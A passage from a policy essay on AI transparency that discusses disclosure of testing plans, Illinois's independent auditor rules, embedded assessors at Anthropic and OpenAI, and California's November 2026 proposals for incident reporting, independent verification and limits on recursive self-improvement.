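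Belfield would also have companies announce before training who will test the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks. This disclosure would take little effort, and it would be useful even to people who never see a test result. If a company promised outside testers eight weeks and then gave them one, anyone could notice the difference and ask the company to explain it.

For the most commercially sensitive items, Belfield mainly sets out the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure and leaves others to weigh them. The democratic-relevance test can help with some of these items. The public has a strong claim to know whether a company expects its next model to cross a danger threshold, because the answer could change what a legislature does this year. The exact amount of computing power is useful mostly for checking that prediction, which a government could do. Training dates fall somewhere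 in between. Belfield argues that publishing them would give schools, universities and job centres time to prepare, but a rough date would be enough for that and would reveal less to competitors than an exact one.

### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can see confidential evidence and publish conclusions about it, which gives the public more than a company's own word but less than the full record. Illinois will require a version of this from 2028, when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions.

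The auditor can read the unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking and keep the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the regulator.

Illinois's audit has two weaknesses. It tests compliance, so a company that followed a poor framework could pass. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars other financial ties and forbids making payment depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

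Embedded assessors go further, because they work inside a company over a longer period and can examine how it uses its own models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving them the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee has. Their assessments would be continuous and cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

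On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because examiners work for the government and banks cannot refuse them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, Anthropic's lack of a veto is valuable because the company cannot suppress an unwelcome conclusion, even if it can remove some of the evidence.

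In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors should make it harder for one friendly or careless group to mislead the public, but only if their scopes overlap. If each examines a different subject, the public still has only one outside opinion on each subject.

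In METR's earlier work, Anthropic made heavy redactions, and OpenAI set narrow terms for the Hugging Face investigation. These conditions matter because even an assessor with excellent access can leave voters without the fact they most need, if it was outside the scope or the company removed it.

The state laws already make companies describe and justify the redactions in their own documents, and the same rule could easily apply to assessors' reports. Assessors could also state whether the removed passages would change a reader's view of the risk, as METR and Redwood did in August. Delays need a limit too, because companies can change quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in two months, so a report on agents published six months late would be out of date.

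Embedded assessors add to public knowledge, but mostly through judgments that the public cannot check. They do not automatically inform officials, who may learn of a problem only when everyone else does. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a company can refuse them, and the public then gets no comparable report.

### The proposals of November 2026

Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, explain that states want more evidence because AI changes quickly. A law passed too soon may lock in the wrong policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their answer is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims.

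The study also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Officials would learn more from the fuller incident reports it calls for, but under the current exemption the public would learn about them only through the yearly totals. Better evaluation could also inform the public, but only if evaluators are allowed to publish their findings.

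The careers of the study's contributors illustrate a problem with letting only a few experts see the evidence. By the time the study appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives companies' reports. Dean Ball, who had argued alongside Kokotajlo for more openness and who advised on the study, had moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the study, and a government office needs people who understand AI. But regulators, companies and their critics recruit from the same small group, which makes it more important that others can read the evidence.

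Eight days later, on 18 November, California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and use, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, and could cap recursive self-improvement.

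Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a selection of favourable reactions, adds some detail about the proposals. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says they include mandatory embedded evaluators. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, welcomes the idea of classing a company as "large" if it spends heavily on research, whatever its revenue. A rich but unprofitable developer could then no longer avoid publishing its risk results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers.

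Some of the recommendations would inform the public, and others only officials. Expanding incident reporting would give the state a better record, perhaps including events like the attack on Hugging Face. But as long as the reports are exempt from the public records law, a Californian would see only a larger yearly total. That would still be an improvement, because a count of 40 lesser incidents is more useful to someone voting on inspections than a count of zero critical ones.

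The governor's summary promises "transparency into automated AI R&D and RSI" (recursive self-improvement) but does not say who would receive the information. If companies report only to the state, officials could enforce a cap without the public knowing how close companies were to it. Voters would then have to judge a limit that might deprive them of new medicines or protect them from a disaster, without knowing whether it had ever stopped any research. Publishing the cap and each company's approximate distance from it would give voters that information, but it might also show each company how fast its rivals were moving.

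Independent verification could serve either audience, depending on terms the legislature has not yet written. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start in January on laws for "full incident reporting" and independent verification. Bullock praised the proposals on incident reporting but warned that a lot depends on the details of the text. For example, the legislature could narrow the records exemption in SB 53 so that an incident report becomes public once the danger it describes has passed.
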